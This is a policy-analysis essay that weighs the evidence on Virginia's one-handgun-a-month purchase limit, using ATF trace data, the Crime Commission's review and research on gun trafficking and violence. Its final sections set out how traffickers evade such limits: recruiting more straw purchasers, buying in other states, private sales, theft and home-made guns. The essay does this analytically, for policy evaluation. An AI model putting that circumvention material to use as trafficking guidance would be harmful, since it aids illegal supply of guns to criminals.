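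The Commission concluded from the 8 per cent denial rate that the limit did not unduly burden lawful buyers. This inference is weak because the rate leaves out anyone who wanted a second handgun but decided that applying under oath was too much trouble.

The Virginia Department of State Police's *Consent Forms Received by the Department of State Police* (1995) stated that the limit had not significantly affected the number of multiple handgun purchases, and Blackman made the same point to argue that the law had achieved nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the department's other figures. About 6 per cent of Virginia's handgun sales in 1990 and 1991 were multiple purchases. The State Police ran 436,547 checks for guns of all types in the limit's first two years. Even if only a third were for handguns, 6 per cent of those would be about 8,700, but the police issued fewer than a tenth as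 many certificates for multiple purchases. Either openly declared multiple purchases had fallen steeply, or the department was counting something else.

The State Police warned that the limit might take years to affect crime because so many guns were already in private hands. They also told the Commission that the limit applied only to purchases from licensed dealers, although the statute did not then say so.

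On trafficking, the Commission relied on the Center's study and on ATF's ranking of source states, in which Virginia had dropped from first to eighth since the limit began. The ranking is poor evidence. An appendix to the same report places Virginia third among sources of guns for New York, behind New York itself and Florida, and first for Washington. Many of the guns traced in 1994 were bought before the limit, so a drop this quick may be partly due to a change in what ATF was tracing, as Blackman suspected.

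The Commission also considered South Carolina, then the only other state with a limit. ATF had once traced 39 per cent of the guns recovered in New York City investigations to South Carolina, but by 1992 the share was 3 per cent. Handgun thefts followed similar trends in the two states from 1972 to 1991, although only South Carolina had a limit. This was evidence against critics' prediction that a limit would drive criminals to steal more guns.

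The subcommittee voted 6 to 2 on the day of the hearing to keep the law unchanged. Delegate Howard Copeland proposed the motion, and Delegate James Almand, who had sponsored the limit in 1993, seconded it. Delegate Raymond Guest and Senator Edgar Robb voted against. The full Commission adopted the recommendation in November 1995, finding that the limit had achieved "its intended effect".

Later accounts sometimes exaggerate that effect. Connection Newspapers reported that Virginia's share of New York City's crime guns fell from 41 to 15 per cent within two years. The 41 per cent is a share of all the guns in the 1991 sample, but the 15 per cent appears to be Weil and Knox's figure for Virginia's share of southeastern guns recovered in New York State. Measured the same way, Virginia's share fell from 38 to 15 per cent. The newspaper also reported that Virginia was again a top supplier by 2006,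 and quoted a gun-control campaigner who blamed the law's growing list of exemptions.

### Counts from 1994 to 2023

ATF publishes yearly tables of the states where traced guns were last sold, which allow a rough test of the effects of the limit's repeal and return. Lucas (2012), in *Federal report tracks NY crime guns to many states*, reported that 407 of the guns traced in New York in 2011, the last full year before the repeal, came from Virginia. The later New York figures come from reports such as ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* for 2021. For Maryland, the table uses rounded figures from AP's *ATF Finds Nearly Half of Guns in Maryland Bought Locally*. The figure for Washington is the one the State Police gave the Crime Commission.

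| Recovered in | Year | Virginia's limit | Guns traced to Virginia | Guns with a known source state | Virginia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | 1994 | In force | 266 | About 900 | 29.6% | Virginia State Crime Commission |
| Maryland | 2017 | None | About 880 | About 5,900 | About 15% | AP |
| New York | 2011 | In force | 407 | – | – | Lucas |
| New York | 2012 | Ended 1 July | 458 | 4,850 | 9.4% | ATF |
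| New York | 2013 | None | 423 | 4,784 | 8.8% | ATF |
| New York | 2017 | None | 426 | 5,565 | 7.7% | ATF |
| New York | 2020 | Returned 1 July | 491 | 4,897 | 10.0% | ATF |
| New York | 2021 | In force | 622 | 6,896 | 9.0% | ATF |
| New York | 2022 | In force | 684 | 8,158 | 8.4% | ATF |
| New York | 2023 | In force | 634 | 7,788 | 8.1% | ATF |

There is only one figure each for Washington and Maryland, so they can't show a change over time. They do show how much distance matters, since Virginia supplied a much larger share of the traced guns in these neighbouring places than in New York. Some of those guns crossed the border with commuters, people moving house and thieves, whom a purchase limit does not affect. Washington's leading source counties were the ones next to the city. In 2023 Virginia and the five other source states on the Interstate 95 route together supplied more than a third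 of Maryland's traced guns, according to Everytown's *Gun Trafficking and Crime Guns in Maryland*.

### After the repeal

NRA-ILA, in *New Yorkers Push for Handgun Rationing in Virginia* (2017), found no increase in Virginia guns traced from New York after Virginia repealed its limit in 2012. It counted 1,265 in the three years before the repeal (2009 to 2011) and 1,259 in the three years after (2013 to 2015). Virginia's share stayed at around 8 or 9 per cent throughout. If the limit was holding back traffickers in 2012, these figures should have risen after the repeal.

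A comparison like Weil and Knox's gives the same result. Of the guns traced from New York to the five largest southeastern sources (Virginia, the Carolinas, Georgia and Florida), 23 per cent came from Virginia in 2011 and 19 per cent in 2017, after five years without a limit. Supporters of the limit had predicted that Virginia's share would rise without it.

These comparisons could have missed a modest effect, because most of the guns recovered in New York are old. In 2013, 81 per cent of those with a known time-to-crime had been sold at least three years earlier. If Virginia's guns were typical, only about 170 of the 1,259 had been sold after the repeal. If new trafficking had doubled, it would have added about 170 guns and raised the total by 13 per cent, which should have been visible. If new trafficking had risen by a quarter, it would have added only about 40 guns, fewer than the increase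 of 51 between 2011 and 2012.

NRA-ILA's figures are therefore good evidence that the repeal did not cause the surge of guns into other states that some opponents of repeal had feared. The figures would also be expected if the permit exemption had already made the limit mostly ineffective. They provide little evidence about the effect of the stricter 1993 limit.

Some traffickers took advantage of the repeal. In the 2017 New York case, which involved about 200 guns, investigators recorded one of the accused boasting, "I can go get 20 guns from the store tomorrow." Under the limit, he would have needed 20 recruits to buy that many in a day, or fewer if some had carry permits. But this case doesn't show whether the total flow of guns increased, because trafficking rings also operated before the repeal.

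Gun sales rose after the repeal, but this is weak evidence that the limit had restrained them. Handgun sales in Virginia were 29 per cent higher in July 2012, the first month without the limit, than in July 2011, according to *Sales Soar After Repeal of Virginia's One-Gun-A-Month Law* (2012), an article in the NRA magazine *Shooting Illustrated*. The article also notes that sales were rising nationally. Manufacturers' liability for federal tax on pistols and revolvers had grown by 35 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2012, so Virginia's increase may simply have been part of the national one.

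No academic study seems to have measured how the repeal affected the flow of guns. One obstacle is access to data. Weil and Knox obtained records of individual guns through a freedom of information request, but the law now bars ATF from releasing most trace information to the public, as The Trace's *ATF Gun Traces (U.S.)* (2025) explains. The yearly tables that ATF can publish sort guns by date of recovery, so researchers can't use them to check, as the 1996 study did, whether Virginia's share changed among guns bought after a particular day.

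### After the return

The figures since 2020 at first seem more favourable to the limit. Virginia's share of New York's traced guns fell every year, from 10.0 per cent in 2020 to 8.1 per cent in 2023. The number of guns traced to Virginia rose from 491 to 634, but ATF also traced many more guns to every state. Virginia's share of the guns from the five largest southeastern sources fell from 22 to 19 per cent.

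Part of this fall was probably a return to normal after an unusual year. Virginia's share in 2023 was still slightly above its share in 2017, when there was no limit. South Carolina had no limit in these years, and its share of New York's traced guns fell from 8.7 to 7.6 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Georgia's share also fell, from 12.9 to 12.2 per cent. Virginia's decline was somewhat steeper than either, so the limit may have had a small effect.

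The surge in gun sales in 2020 makes it even harder to isolate the limit's effect. Guns less than a year old made up 9 per cent of New York's dated traces in 2017, 17 per cent in 2020 and 21 per cent in 2021. Their share was back to 11 per cent by 2023, but the number of guns aged two to three years had risen from 336 in 2017 to 1,070. The guns of that age traced in 2023 were bought in 2020 and 2021. Some of those from Virginia were bought in the first half of 2020, before the limit returned, but they appear in the traces for a year when it was in force.

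The legislature had approved the limit by April 2020, so traffickers and ordinary buyers had months to stock up before it took effect. Guns stockpiled that June could have supplied New York for some time, making the limit look less effective in its first years than it would later be. Any effect should also be smaller than in 1993, because permit holders are still exempt.

A fair test of the restored limit would sort guns by purchase date, as Weil and Knox did, but would separate handguns from rifles and allow the same time after purchase for guns in each group to be recovered. It could compare Virginia handguns bought in the first half of 2021 with those bought in the first half of 2019, then compare that change with the change in Georgia and the Carolinas over the same months. It would also need to record whether each buyer held a carry permit, since permit holders are exempt from the limit.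 If the share from buyers without permits fell while the share from permit holders rose, the limit would be working on the people it still covers, and traffickers would be using the exemption to avoid it.

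## What do studies of other states and of gun violence show?

Studies of many states show that guns tend to move from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones. Much less evidence exists on purchase limits. The most direct comparison found that they had no effect on trafficking within a state, and the main reviews of gun-policy research give no estimate of how a limit affects the number of people shot.

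### From the source of a gun to a shooting

Evidence about where crime guns come from doesn't show how many guns reach criminals, and neither the source of the guns nor their number shows how many people criminals shoot. Campaigners for purchase limits, however, often treat less trafficking and less violence as a single result. Giffords, for example, calls limits on bulk purchases "proven to reduce gun trafficking and consequently gun violence".

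Weil and Knox found that Virginia's share fell, but this may mean only that traffickers bought their guns in other states. Even if fewer guns reached the Northeast, gun violence may not have fallen, because people who couldn't get a new gun might have borrowed or stolen an older one, or might never have fired the new one.

The National Academies chapter treats this as a problem of substitution. A law that makes new guns harder to get reduces criminals' demand for new guns but may increase their demand for used ones, and the increase could cancel most of the reduction. Suppose a limit stops *x* guns a year from reaching criminals, criminals replace a share *s* of them from other sources, and each missing gun would have wounded or killed *v* people on average. The limit then prevents this many shootings:

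*x* × (1 − *s*) × *v*

If a purchase limit keeps 1,000 guns from criminals, and one in 50 of those guns would have been used in a shooting, the limit prevents 16 shootings when criminals replace a fifth of the guns and only four when they replace four-fifths. Weil and Knox's study is evidence about how many guns a limit blocks, for guns from one state. Good estimates of the share that criminals replace and the share used in shootings don't seem to exist for any purchase limit.

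Surveys of prisoners don't reveal *s*, although some researchers have used them to argue that criminals can always find another gun. Prisoners in different cities named many sources, but that doesn't mean each prisoner could have switched to another source if he had lost his own. Traces have a similar weakness. If every gun that police seize after a city tightens its rules comes from elsewhere, the people who used to buy locally may have been left without guns, or they may all have found a supplier out of town.

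Street prices would help show whether a law keeps guns from criminals. If guns remain as cheap and as easy to find as before, the law has almost certainly failed to do so. But when the National Academies chapter appeared, nobody had collected prices systematically for long enough to run that test.

The chapter also points out that a delay can be valuable in itself, because a person may want a gun far more in the hours after an insult than a day later. This argument supports waiting periods better than purchase limits, because a limit delays the trafficker, and his customers wait only if street sellers run short of guns.

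### Trafficking within a state

Researchers tested purchase limits directly in a comparison of 54 American cities, published in 2009. They combined information on state gun-sale laws, a survey of law-enforcement agencies' efforts to make sellers comply, and traces of crime guns. Cities had less in-state trafficking where gun dealers faced comprehensive regulation and oversight, and where the state regulated private handgun sales. They observed no effect from one-handgun-a-month limits.

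This is the best evidence against purchase limits as a local measure, since a limit should hinder someone who buys in bulk to resell in the same state, but it is still fairly weak. Before 2009 the only states with a limit were California, Maryland, Virginia and, until 2004, South Carolina, so the result depends on cities in three or four states. With so few cities to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. The limits in California and Virginia also had large exemptions.

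The comparison also covers the cities at only one point in time, so it can't separate the effect of a law, including a purchase limit, from the conditions that led a state to pass it. For example, in-state trafficking was lower where buyers needed a permit that officials could refuse at their discretion, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for local gun ownership. The permits may have reduced trafficking by reducing ownership, or states with few gun owners may have found it easier to pass permit laws.

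These findings are compatible with those of Weil and Knox, who studied guns that left Virginia. A limit could disrupt shipments to New York but have little effect on pistol sales between neighbours in Richmond.

### Guns that cross state lines

Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used traces to match the states where police recovered crime guns with the states that supplied them. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and the flows were larger between nearby states. He also found that more criminals had guns in states whose neighbours had weak laws. This result matters most here because it concerns whether criminals have guns, not only where the guns came from.

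When a source state adopts a purchase limit, its own residents bear the inconvenience, while much of the benefit goes to people in the states that its guns would have reached. That benefit is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's choice creates for others. This mismatch may help explain why Virginia is the only one of the six source states on the Interstate 95 route that has a limit. But Knight's main findings are about strict and weak laws in general, and they don't show how much a purchase limit contributes.

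Later research has the same gap. *Firearm laws and the network of firearm movement among US states* used eight years of traces from all 50 states and describes guns as moving through a complicated web of states, which one state's laws may not be enough to control. It reports associations and does not claim that the laws caused them. It also did not measure how far guns from elsewhere offset the effect of a strict state's laws, which one would need to know to judge a purchase limit in New Jersey or Maryland.

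### Following states over time

Studies that follow the same states for several years can give better evidence of cause and effect than studies that compare states in a single year. They are less common, partly because good data on past state laws were scarce, according to *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026). RAND, a research organisation, has spent ten years reviewing studies of gun policy.

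The usual method is a two-way fixed-effects model. It gives each state its own baseline and each year its own national level, then estimates a law's effect from what happened in states that changed the law compared with states that did not. In symbols,

*y*(*s*, *t*) = *a*(*s*) + *b*(*t*) + *βL*(*s*, *t*) + *e*(*s*, *t*)

where *y* is the outcome in state *s* and year *t*, *a* is the state's baseline, *b* is the national level that year, *L* is 1 when the law is in force and 0 when it is not, *β* is the law's effect, and *e* is everything else. If an outcome rose by four points in a state that repealed a law and by one point in the others, the model would attribute three points to the repeal.

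*State Firearm Laws and Interstate Transfer of Guns in the USA, 2006–2016* applied this method to all 50 states. It tested whether eight laws, on subjects such as dealer licensing, sales restrictions, background checks and straw purchases, were associated with the percentage of traced crime guns recovered in a state that had also been sold there. Four were associated with a significantly lower percentage: waiting periods for handguns, permits to buy a gun, a ban on possession by people convicted of violent misdemeanours, and a requirement to give up guns after losing the right to own them. Each additional gun law of any kind was associated with a decrease of 1.6 percentage points.

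A purchase limit is not one of the four, so the study provides no support for one. But this method could hardly have produced a reliable estimate for purchase limits in those years, because only two states changed theirs. New Jersey, which had strict gun laws, adopted a limit in 2009. Virginia, a source state, repealed its limit in 2012, when the law already had many exemptions. California and Maryland had limits throughout, so the model would have treated any effect there as part of each state's baseline.

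With so few changes in the law to study, other events in the same state at the same time can distort the result. Virginia, for example, adopted tougher penalties for dealers alongside its limit in 1993. A fixed-effects model can separate the effects of two laws only if some states adopt one without the other or adopt them at different times.

The in-state percentage is also a poor measure of gun trafficking out of Virginia, which the state's limit was meant to reduce. A pistol that a trafficker takes from Richmond to New York counts in New York's figures and not in Virginia's, so a limit that stopped such trips could leave Virginia's percentage unchanged. A fall in the percentage doesn't prove that criminals had fewer guns, either. If police in a state recover 700 local guns and 300 from elsewhere one year, and 500 of each the next, the in-state share falls from 70 to 50 per cent but the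 total is still 1,000. The percentage is therefore not enough to support the study's inference that the four laws reduced access to guns.

Researchers now have more changes to study, because Virginia, Connecticut and California have changed their rules since the start of 2020. But these are only three states, and the surge in gun sales during 2020 makes the effect of Virginia's change harder to measure.

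Maryland's 1996 limit might have been a good case to study by itself, but there seems to be no published evaluation of it. Koper's research on handguns sold around Baltimore in the 1990s measured how risky multiple purchases were, not whether the limit reduced trafficking.

### Homicide and other violence

From 2010 to 2019, 275,345 Americans died after being shot by other people and 803,393 went to emergency departments, according to *Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers*. In 2019, criminals committed violent crimes such as assault, robbery and murder with more than 30,000 of the guns that ATF traced to a purchase. That is about a tenth of the guns ATF traces to a purchaser in a typical year, so a fall in traced guns from one state would not necessarily bring a matching fall in violence.

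The Brady Act, whose background checks began in 1994, provides the best evidence of what happens when a trafficking route closes. Criminals in Chicago had got many of their guns from southern states, especially Mississippi, and the act largely shut down that route. Philip Cook and Anthony Braga, whose work the National Academies chapter summarises, found that the share of Chicago's homicides committed with guns did not fall afterwards. A larger share of the city's crime handguns came from shops in Illinois, as one would expect if traffickers had started buying closer to the city.

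Jens Ludwig and Cook also compared the 32 states where the Brady Act changed the rules with states that already had similar laws. They found no significant difference in homicide, though gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. They suggested that people who could no longer buy from a shop had turned to private sellers.

These studies of the Brady Act show that a law can redirect trafficking without a visible fall in killings, which weakens any argument that goes directly from Weil and Knox's result to lives saved in New York. They don't show that a purchase limit would also fail to reduce homicide, because the Brady Act screened buyers without limiting how many guns they could buy.

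Research on neighbouring states points in the other direction. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* describes an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which covered all states from 2000 to 2017 and found more firearm deaths in states whose neighbours had weaker gun laws. This fits the idea that guns from lax states cause harm elsewhere, but firearm deaths include suicides, and neighbouring states are alike in many ways besides their laws. The finding also concerns the general strength of gun laws, so it can't be credited to purchase limits.

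Even a drastic law can be hard to assess from homicide figures. In the 1970s the District of Columbia banned residents from buying handguns and from possessing any they had not already registered. Colin Loftin and colleagues studied the years 1968 to 1987 and found that gun homicides in the city fell by 25 per cent after the ban, with no consistent change in nearby suburbs. Chester Britt and colleagues then showed that Baltimore had a similar decline without a change in its handgun laws. When they added two more years of data, the ban's apparent effect disappeared. The National Academies chapter concludes that the case provides no firm evidence either way.

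A purchase limit is a much smaller change than a handgun ban, so any effect on homicide would be harder to detect. The National Academies chapter gives about 6,500 handgun homicides in 1999 and 70 million handguns, which is about one homicide that year for every 10,000 handguns. Suppose a purchase limit keeps 500 handguns a year out of a city, that nobody replaces them, and that each would have been 50 times as likely as the average handgun to be used in a homicide. After five years, the city would have 2,500 fewer of these guns and 12 or 13 fewer homicides a year.

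That would be a valuable result, but in a city with 1,000 homicides a year, the number varies by around 30 through chance alone, so nobody could detect the effect from yearly totals. If traffickers replaced four-fifths of the guns, the limit would save two or three lives a year and be even harder to detect. Combining data from many states would help if many had changed their laws, but few have. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes the same difficulty for gun laws in general, since there are only 50 states to compare and homicide is statistically rare.

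The lack of a proven effect on homicide is therefore weak evidence that purchase limits don't save lives. It is stronger evidence against a large effect, which studies would have been more likely to detect.

### What the evidence reviews concluded

Three major American reviews have assessed research on gun laws. *Firearms Laws and the Reduction of Violence* (Hahn, Bilukha and colleagues, 2005) reported the findings of the earliest, which was done for the Task Force on Community Preventive Services, an independent panel supported by the federal health department. The National Academies review came out at about the same time. RAND published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review in January 2026.

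| Review | Research covered | Position on purchase limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues, 2005 | Studies published from 1979 to March 2001 | Did not review them, but listed them among laws that merit study |
| National Academies, 2005 | Relied on Weil and Knox for purchase limits | Promising in principle, with an unknown effect on violence |
| RAND, January 2026 | 207 studies of 18 types of policy | Seems not to have reviewed them |

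The task force found "insufficient" evidence on every law it reviewed, including bans on particular guns, waiting periods, licensing and registration. Hahn and colleagues explain that this means nobody yet knows what effect, if any, a law has, not that the law has no effect. The task force's review does not prove that purchase limits fail, because it made no finding about them and an "insufficient" finding would not have been proof of failure.

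The task force looked for effects on murder, serious assault, robbery, rape, suicide and accidental shootings. Where it could, it counted all homicides or suicides, not only those involving guns, because people without a gun may use another method. Weil and Knox studied the source state of traced guns, which is not one of those outcomes, so their result could not have shown what the task force wanted to know, however well they carried out the study.

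The National Academies committee considered their study and accepted that Virginia's role as a source of guns for New York and Massachusetts had shrunk. It warned that guns from other states might have replaced Virginia's. It also noted that the study did not address how many guns people bought or owned, or how much harm criminals did with them. The committee argued that a limit can reduce violence only if new guns become harder for criminals to get and equally harmful guns are not just as accessible elsewhere.

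RAND grades the evidence for each effect of a policy, and a grade of "no studies" or "inconclusive" does not mean that the policy fails. In an earlier edition of RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy*, "no studies" means that no research on the effect met RAND's standards for separating cause from coincidence, and "inconclusive" means, broadly, that studies of similar quality pointed in different directions.

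Purchase limits don't appear to have received even those grades. RAND's *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* shows what specialists expect from 19 policies and links to RAND's analysis of the research on 17 of them, but not on gun purchase limits. The experts also judged a stricter limit than Virginia's, under which a state agency would receive a report of every sale, including private ones, and flag anyone who bought a second handgun within 30 days. Even if they favoured that design, they would not be predicting the effects of a limit that exempts permit holders and misses most private sales.

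RAND has found better evidence for some related laws. In its 2026 edition, RAND is more confident than before that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicide, but *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND still grades this evidence as limited. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) found moderate evidence, the second-highest grade, that requiring background checks on private sales reduces homicide.

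Both findings are relevant to purchase limits because permits and private-sale checks can also help the authorities count each buyer's purchases. A legislature that wants to reduce homicide has more evidence for either measure than for a limit. But if it adopted all three at once and homicides fell, researchers would have little chance of working out how much the limit contributed.

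## How do traffickers get round a limit?

Under a purchase limit, a trafficker can still get as many handguns as he wants, but he has to recruit more buyers, wait longer or find guns that the limit doesn't cover. How much trafficking a limit prevents depends on how difficult and expensive those alternatives are, and on how easily his customers can get guns from someone else.

### The arithmetic of a cap

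Suppose a trafficker has *k* buyers who can pass the background check, the law allows each of them *C* handguns per period, and he keeps going for *T* periods. The most he can buy is

*N* = *k* × *C* × *T*

So he needs *N* / (*C* × *T*) buyers, rounded up. To get 200 handguns in a year under a limit of one a month, he needs 200 / 12, which rounds up to 17 buyers. With no limit, he needs one. The table gives the number for other caps and deadlines.

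| Time allowed to buy 200 handguns | No limit | Three a month | One a month | One every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 67 | 200 | 200 |
| Three months | 1 | 23 | 67 | 200 |
| One year | 1 | 6 | 17 | 50 |
| Five years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

An Alabama man bought 224 handguns from one shop in 11 months. He bought 14 guns in one visit on 18 May 2022 and 14 Glock pistols a week later, according to the plea agreement that Everytown cites. Under a limit of one a month, he could have bought only 11 himself and would have needed 20 helpers to get the rest.

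### What each extra buyer costs

The first effect of a limit is to raise the trafficker's costs. If finding and vetting a recruit costs *f*, on top of a fee for each gun, the limit adds *f* / (*C* × *T*) to the cost of a gun. If *f* were $500, a made-up figure, a recruit who buys one pistol a month for a year would add about $42 a gun, but a recruit who buys only once would add $500. In the earlier illustration of a drive to New York, the trafficker made $350 on each pistol before travel costs, so the trade would still be profitable with the extra $42 but not with the extra $500. A limit therefore raises costs far more for a trafficker in a hurry than for one who can keep the same buyers for a year.

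Each buyer is also a possible informant. If each recruit independently has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leading the police to the trafficker within a year, the trafficker's risk is 5 per cent with one buyer and 58 per cent with 17 (1 − 0.95^17). A careful trafficker can lower that chance by using relatives or by having someone else do the recruiting. But few traffickers seem to use as many as 17 buyers. ATF agents identified 12,416 traffickers in 7,762 cases, or 1.6 per case, although they may have missed some of the people involved.

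A recruit may not fear the police very much, because someone who has bought a single pistol for a friend could reasonably expect only a warning. Agents used warnings, seizures or similar measures in a quarter of the trafficking cases, and they reported closing 65 per cent of those cases without referring anyone for prosecution.

The third burden on traffickers is the extra records, but a limit also partly helps them, because each buyer's own record looks less suspicious. Buying 200 handguns one at a time takes 200 shop visits, forms and background checks, instead of perhaps 15 or 20. Suppose police recover and trace ten of the 200 guns within a year. If one person bought them all, ten traces lead to the same name, and ATF probably has a stack of multiple-sale reports on him. If 17 people bought them one at a time, each has an average of 0.6 traced guns and no multiple-sale reports. Investigators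 would have to connect the buyers with each other to see the pattern.

### A cap on the rate of buying

A purchase limit doesn't restrict how many guns a person may own. Someone who buys one handgun a month may lawfully have 12 after a year and 120 after ten years. A single buyer would need almost 17 years to collect 200, but could do so without ever breaking the limit.

Stockpiling doesn't increase a trafficker's average supply, though. A single buyer who stockpiles for ten months can supply ten pistols at once, but still averages no more than one a month. To sell 200 a year, every year, a trafficker needs 17 buyers. The limit therefore constrains large operations but only weakly constrains small ones, such as the median ATF case of four guns.

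### Where the buying goes

Traffickers who don't want to wait have six main ways round a state's limit on handgun purchases. A national limit would block some of these, and requiring private sales to go through a licensed dealer would block others.

| Way round the limit | Would a national limit close it? | Would a rule on private sales close it? |
|---|---|---|
| More straw purchasers | No | No |
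| Buying in a state without a limit | Yes | No |
| Buying from private owners | Only if it counts private purchases | Yes, if sellers obey and someone counts the purchases |
| Theft | No | No |
| Rifles and other uncounted guns | Only if it counts all firearms | No |
| Home-made guns | Only for parts that count as firearms | No, though it would cover lawful resale |

**Traffickers can use more straw purchasers.** Some rings already have enough people to get round a monthly limit this way. In 2022 six people, all later sentenced to prison, moved more than 60 guns from Mississippi to the Chicago area. One of them bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from a shop in Greenville, Mississippi, in five purchases between April and July. A monthly limit would have stopped him from doing that alone, but if all six could pass a background check, they could have bought 24 pistols in the same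 four months without recruiting anyone else. The New York ring charged in 2017, when Virginia had no limit, was even larger.

Traffickers can buy handguns in other states. *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (Cook and Leitzel, 1996) cites a press report that Maryland overtook Virginia as the leading source of handguns used in violent crime in Washington after Virginia's limit began. Traffickers may have switched to Maryland, but it would also have moved up if Virginia's supply had simply shrunk. California's neighbours Arizona and Nevada have no limit. Everytown reports that police in California recovered more than 37,000 crime guns from those two states between 2019 and 2023, and that the yearly number rose by half. About 26 per cent were recovered within a year of their retail sale, compared with 14 per cent of out-of-state crime guns nationally, so many probably came through traffickers.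 California's other gun laws also give people reasons to buy across the border, so a national purchase limit would remove only some of those reasons.

**Private sales.** The Alabama buyer advertised his guns on Facebook Marketplace as "gun boxes" to avoid its restrictions on gun sales, and he admitted that he didn't ask customers for identification. A state couldn't count the pistols someone bought from sellers like him, because there would be no record of the sales. Cook and Leitzel suggest sending every transfer through a licensed dealer, which would also weaken sellers' standard defence that they didn't know the buyer was barred. Research cited by Everytown associates background checks on all handgun sales with 29 per cent less trafficking across state lines, but states with such laws differ from the others in many ways.

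**Theft.** Gun dealers reported 46,072 guns stolen between 2017 and 2023. Burglars took 19 guns from a shop in Superior, Wisconsin, in 2012, and a thief took at least nine more from the same shop within seconds in 2016. Investigators later linked one pistol stolen from the shop to 27 shootings in 19 months. But it is unclear whether theft could replace a large trafficker's supply. Only 2.8 per cent of guns used in crime in Chicago had ever been reported stolen in the city, according to a Crime and Justice Research Alliance summary of Philip Cook's work. The true share must be higher, because that figure leaves out unreported thefts and guns stolen elsewhere.

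Traffickers can buy guns that a limit doesn't count. Most limits leave out rifles, which made up nearly 19 per cent of the guns in ATF's trafficking cases, but a trafficker's customers in northern cities mostly want guns they can hide. Cook and Leitzel estimated that handguns made up a third of privately owned guns but were used in 80 per cent of gun homicides. Kleck had warned that criminals who couldn't get handguns would turn to rifles and shotguns and kill more people. Cook and Leitzel found no direct evidence for this, and assaults with long guns seemed about as deadly as those with handguns. Buyers can also switch to sellers a rule doesn't cover, as some probably did when only dealers on the Mexican border had to report rifle sales.

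**Home-made guns.** Police recovered and traced about 93,000 home-made guns between 2017 and 2023, roughly 4 per cent of all traced crime guns. Everytown examined 114 federal prosecutions from 2010 to April 2020 and found that criminal enterprises had used or sold more than 1,300 such guns. The number recovered in crimes grew by nearly 1,100 per cent between 2017 and 2021, according to Vital City's *How Criminals Get Their Guns*. Purchase limits can't have caused much of that growth, since very few states had one, but home-made guns give traffickers a source that counts of shop sales don't include.

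### Do restrictions raise the price on the street?

These ways round a limit matter less if they are expensive. Economists and criminologists have long disagreed about whether rules on gun shops make guns scarcer for criminals or criminals just get them elsewhere.

Cook and Leitzel argue that regulating gun shops can affect what criminals buy, because shops and street sellers draw on the same supply. They are answering sceptics who say that gun laws can't have this effect, since the laws regulate shops and criminals rarely buy from them. Cook and Leitzel imagine a tax that adds $25 to the price of every new gun. Some buyers would look for a used gun instead, which would push up the price of used guns. Over the years, lower sales of new guns would also leave fewer used ones, and the price would rise again. A young criminal with little money might then sell his gun sooner or wait longer before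 replacing it, even if he had never entered a shop.

The same reasoning counters the sociologist James Wright's argument that the 200 million guns already in the country could sustain about a century of gun violence even if no more were added. Cook and Leitzel point out that criminal careers are short, so each new group of violent young people has to get its guns from somebody. If the supply of new guns stopped, current owners would want much more money for theirs.

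Unlike a tax, a purchase limit adds nothing to the cost of a first handgun, but it raises costs for people who buy in bulk. The street price therefore rises only if traffickers' guns are hard to replace. Cook and Leitzel doubted that waiting periods, record-keeping and similar burdens on shop sales would do much to keep guns from particular kinds of street buyer unless police also enforced the law against informal sellers.

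The effect of a limit also depends on how criminals respond to a higher price. Vital City's *The Case Against Futility* disputes the view, held by some prominent scholars in the 1980s, that criminals would do whatever it took to get a gun. Figures cited by Cook and Leitzel also count against that view. In a study in Rochester, New York, only a third of gang members had a gun, and in a survey, robbers used guns in about a quarter of street robberies. Some robbers may leave their guns at home because a gun can bring a longer sentence, but it is hard to believe that so many would go without if guns were cheap and easy to get.

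The best evidence that street guns can be expensive comes from Chicago. *Underground Gun Markets* (2007), by Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, draws on interviews with gang members, young people, gun brokers and thieves in a poor part of the South Side. Young people outside gangs had paid $250 to $400, mostly for low-quality pistols that sold legally for $50 to $100. Brokers charged $30 to $50 to arrange a sale, and 30 to 40 per cent of their attempted deals fell through, sometimes because the broker suspected that the customer was an undercover officer. Of 17 regular thieves, only one said he could find a gun in less than a week. Vital City mentions research in Boston that found gang members and drug dealers paying a mark-up of nearly 200 per cent for trafficked handguns. By contrast, juvenile inmates in the survey cited by the National Academies described cheap street guns.

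None of this shows that a purchase limit raised the price. Chicago's ban on most handguns dated from 1982, but Cook and colleagues had no direct test of its effect on availability. They attributed the difficulty mainly to police pressure and to the city's low gun ownership, which predated the ban. Street gangs stayed out of the gun trade because it brought police attention that threatened their drug profits.

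The main evidence on the other side comes from Kleck and Wang's *The Myth of Big-Time Gun Trafficking*. They compared cities by the share of crime guns whose serial number had been removed, which they took as a sign of trafficking. One-gun-a-month limits had no visible effect on that share, and cities with more trafficking did not have a larger share of homicides committed with guns. This is a second negative result for purchase limits, after the 54-city comparison, but both studies had few states with a limit to examine. The measure is also indirect, since a trafficker may start or stop removing serial numbers for reasons unrelated to how many guns he sells. Kleck and Wang also found more trafficking where guns were scarcer, as one would expect if scarcity raises prices and attracts traffickers.

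Kleck argues more broadly that traffickers are easy to replace. *The Myth of Big-Time Gun Trafficking* (2011), an article by the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, reports his view that criminals use many "largely interchangeable low-volume sources". If that were true everywhere, criminals would soon replace almost every gun that a limit blocked. But some thieves in Chicago needed more than a week to find a gun, which doesn't fit well with his view.

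Interviews in New York suggest why both descriptions can be accurate. *Thin markets and thick networks* (Wade, Loeffler and Brunson, 2026) reports on 92 men from violent neighbourhoods in Brooklyn and the Bronx, most of them interviewed in 2017. Asked to rate the difficulty of getting a gun from 1 to 10, 55 per cent answered between 1 and 3, and only 9 per cent answered 7 or more. The men said the difficulty depended mostly on whom a person knew. The sample probably makes guns look easier to get than they are, because it included only men with first-hand experience of obtaining, selling or using an illegal gun, and so would have left out anyone who had tried to get one and given up.

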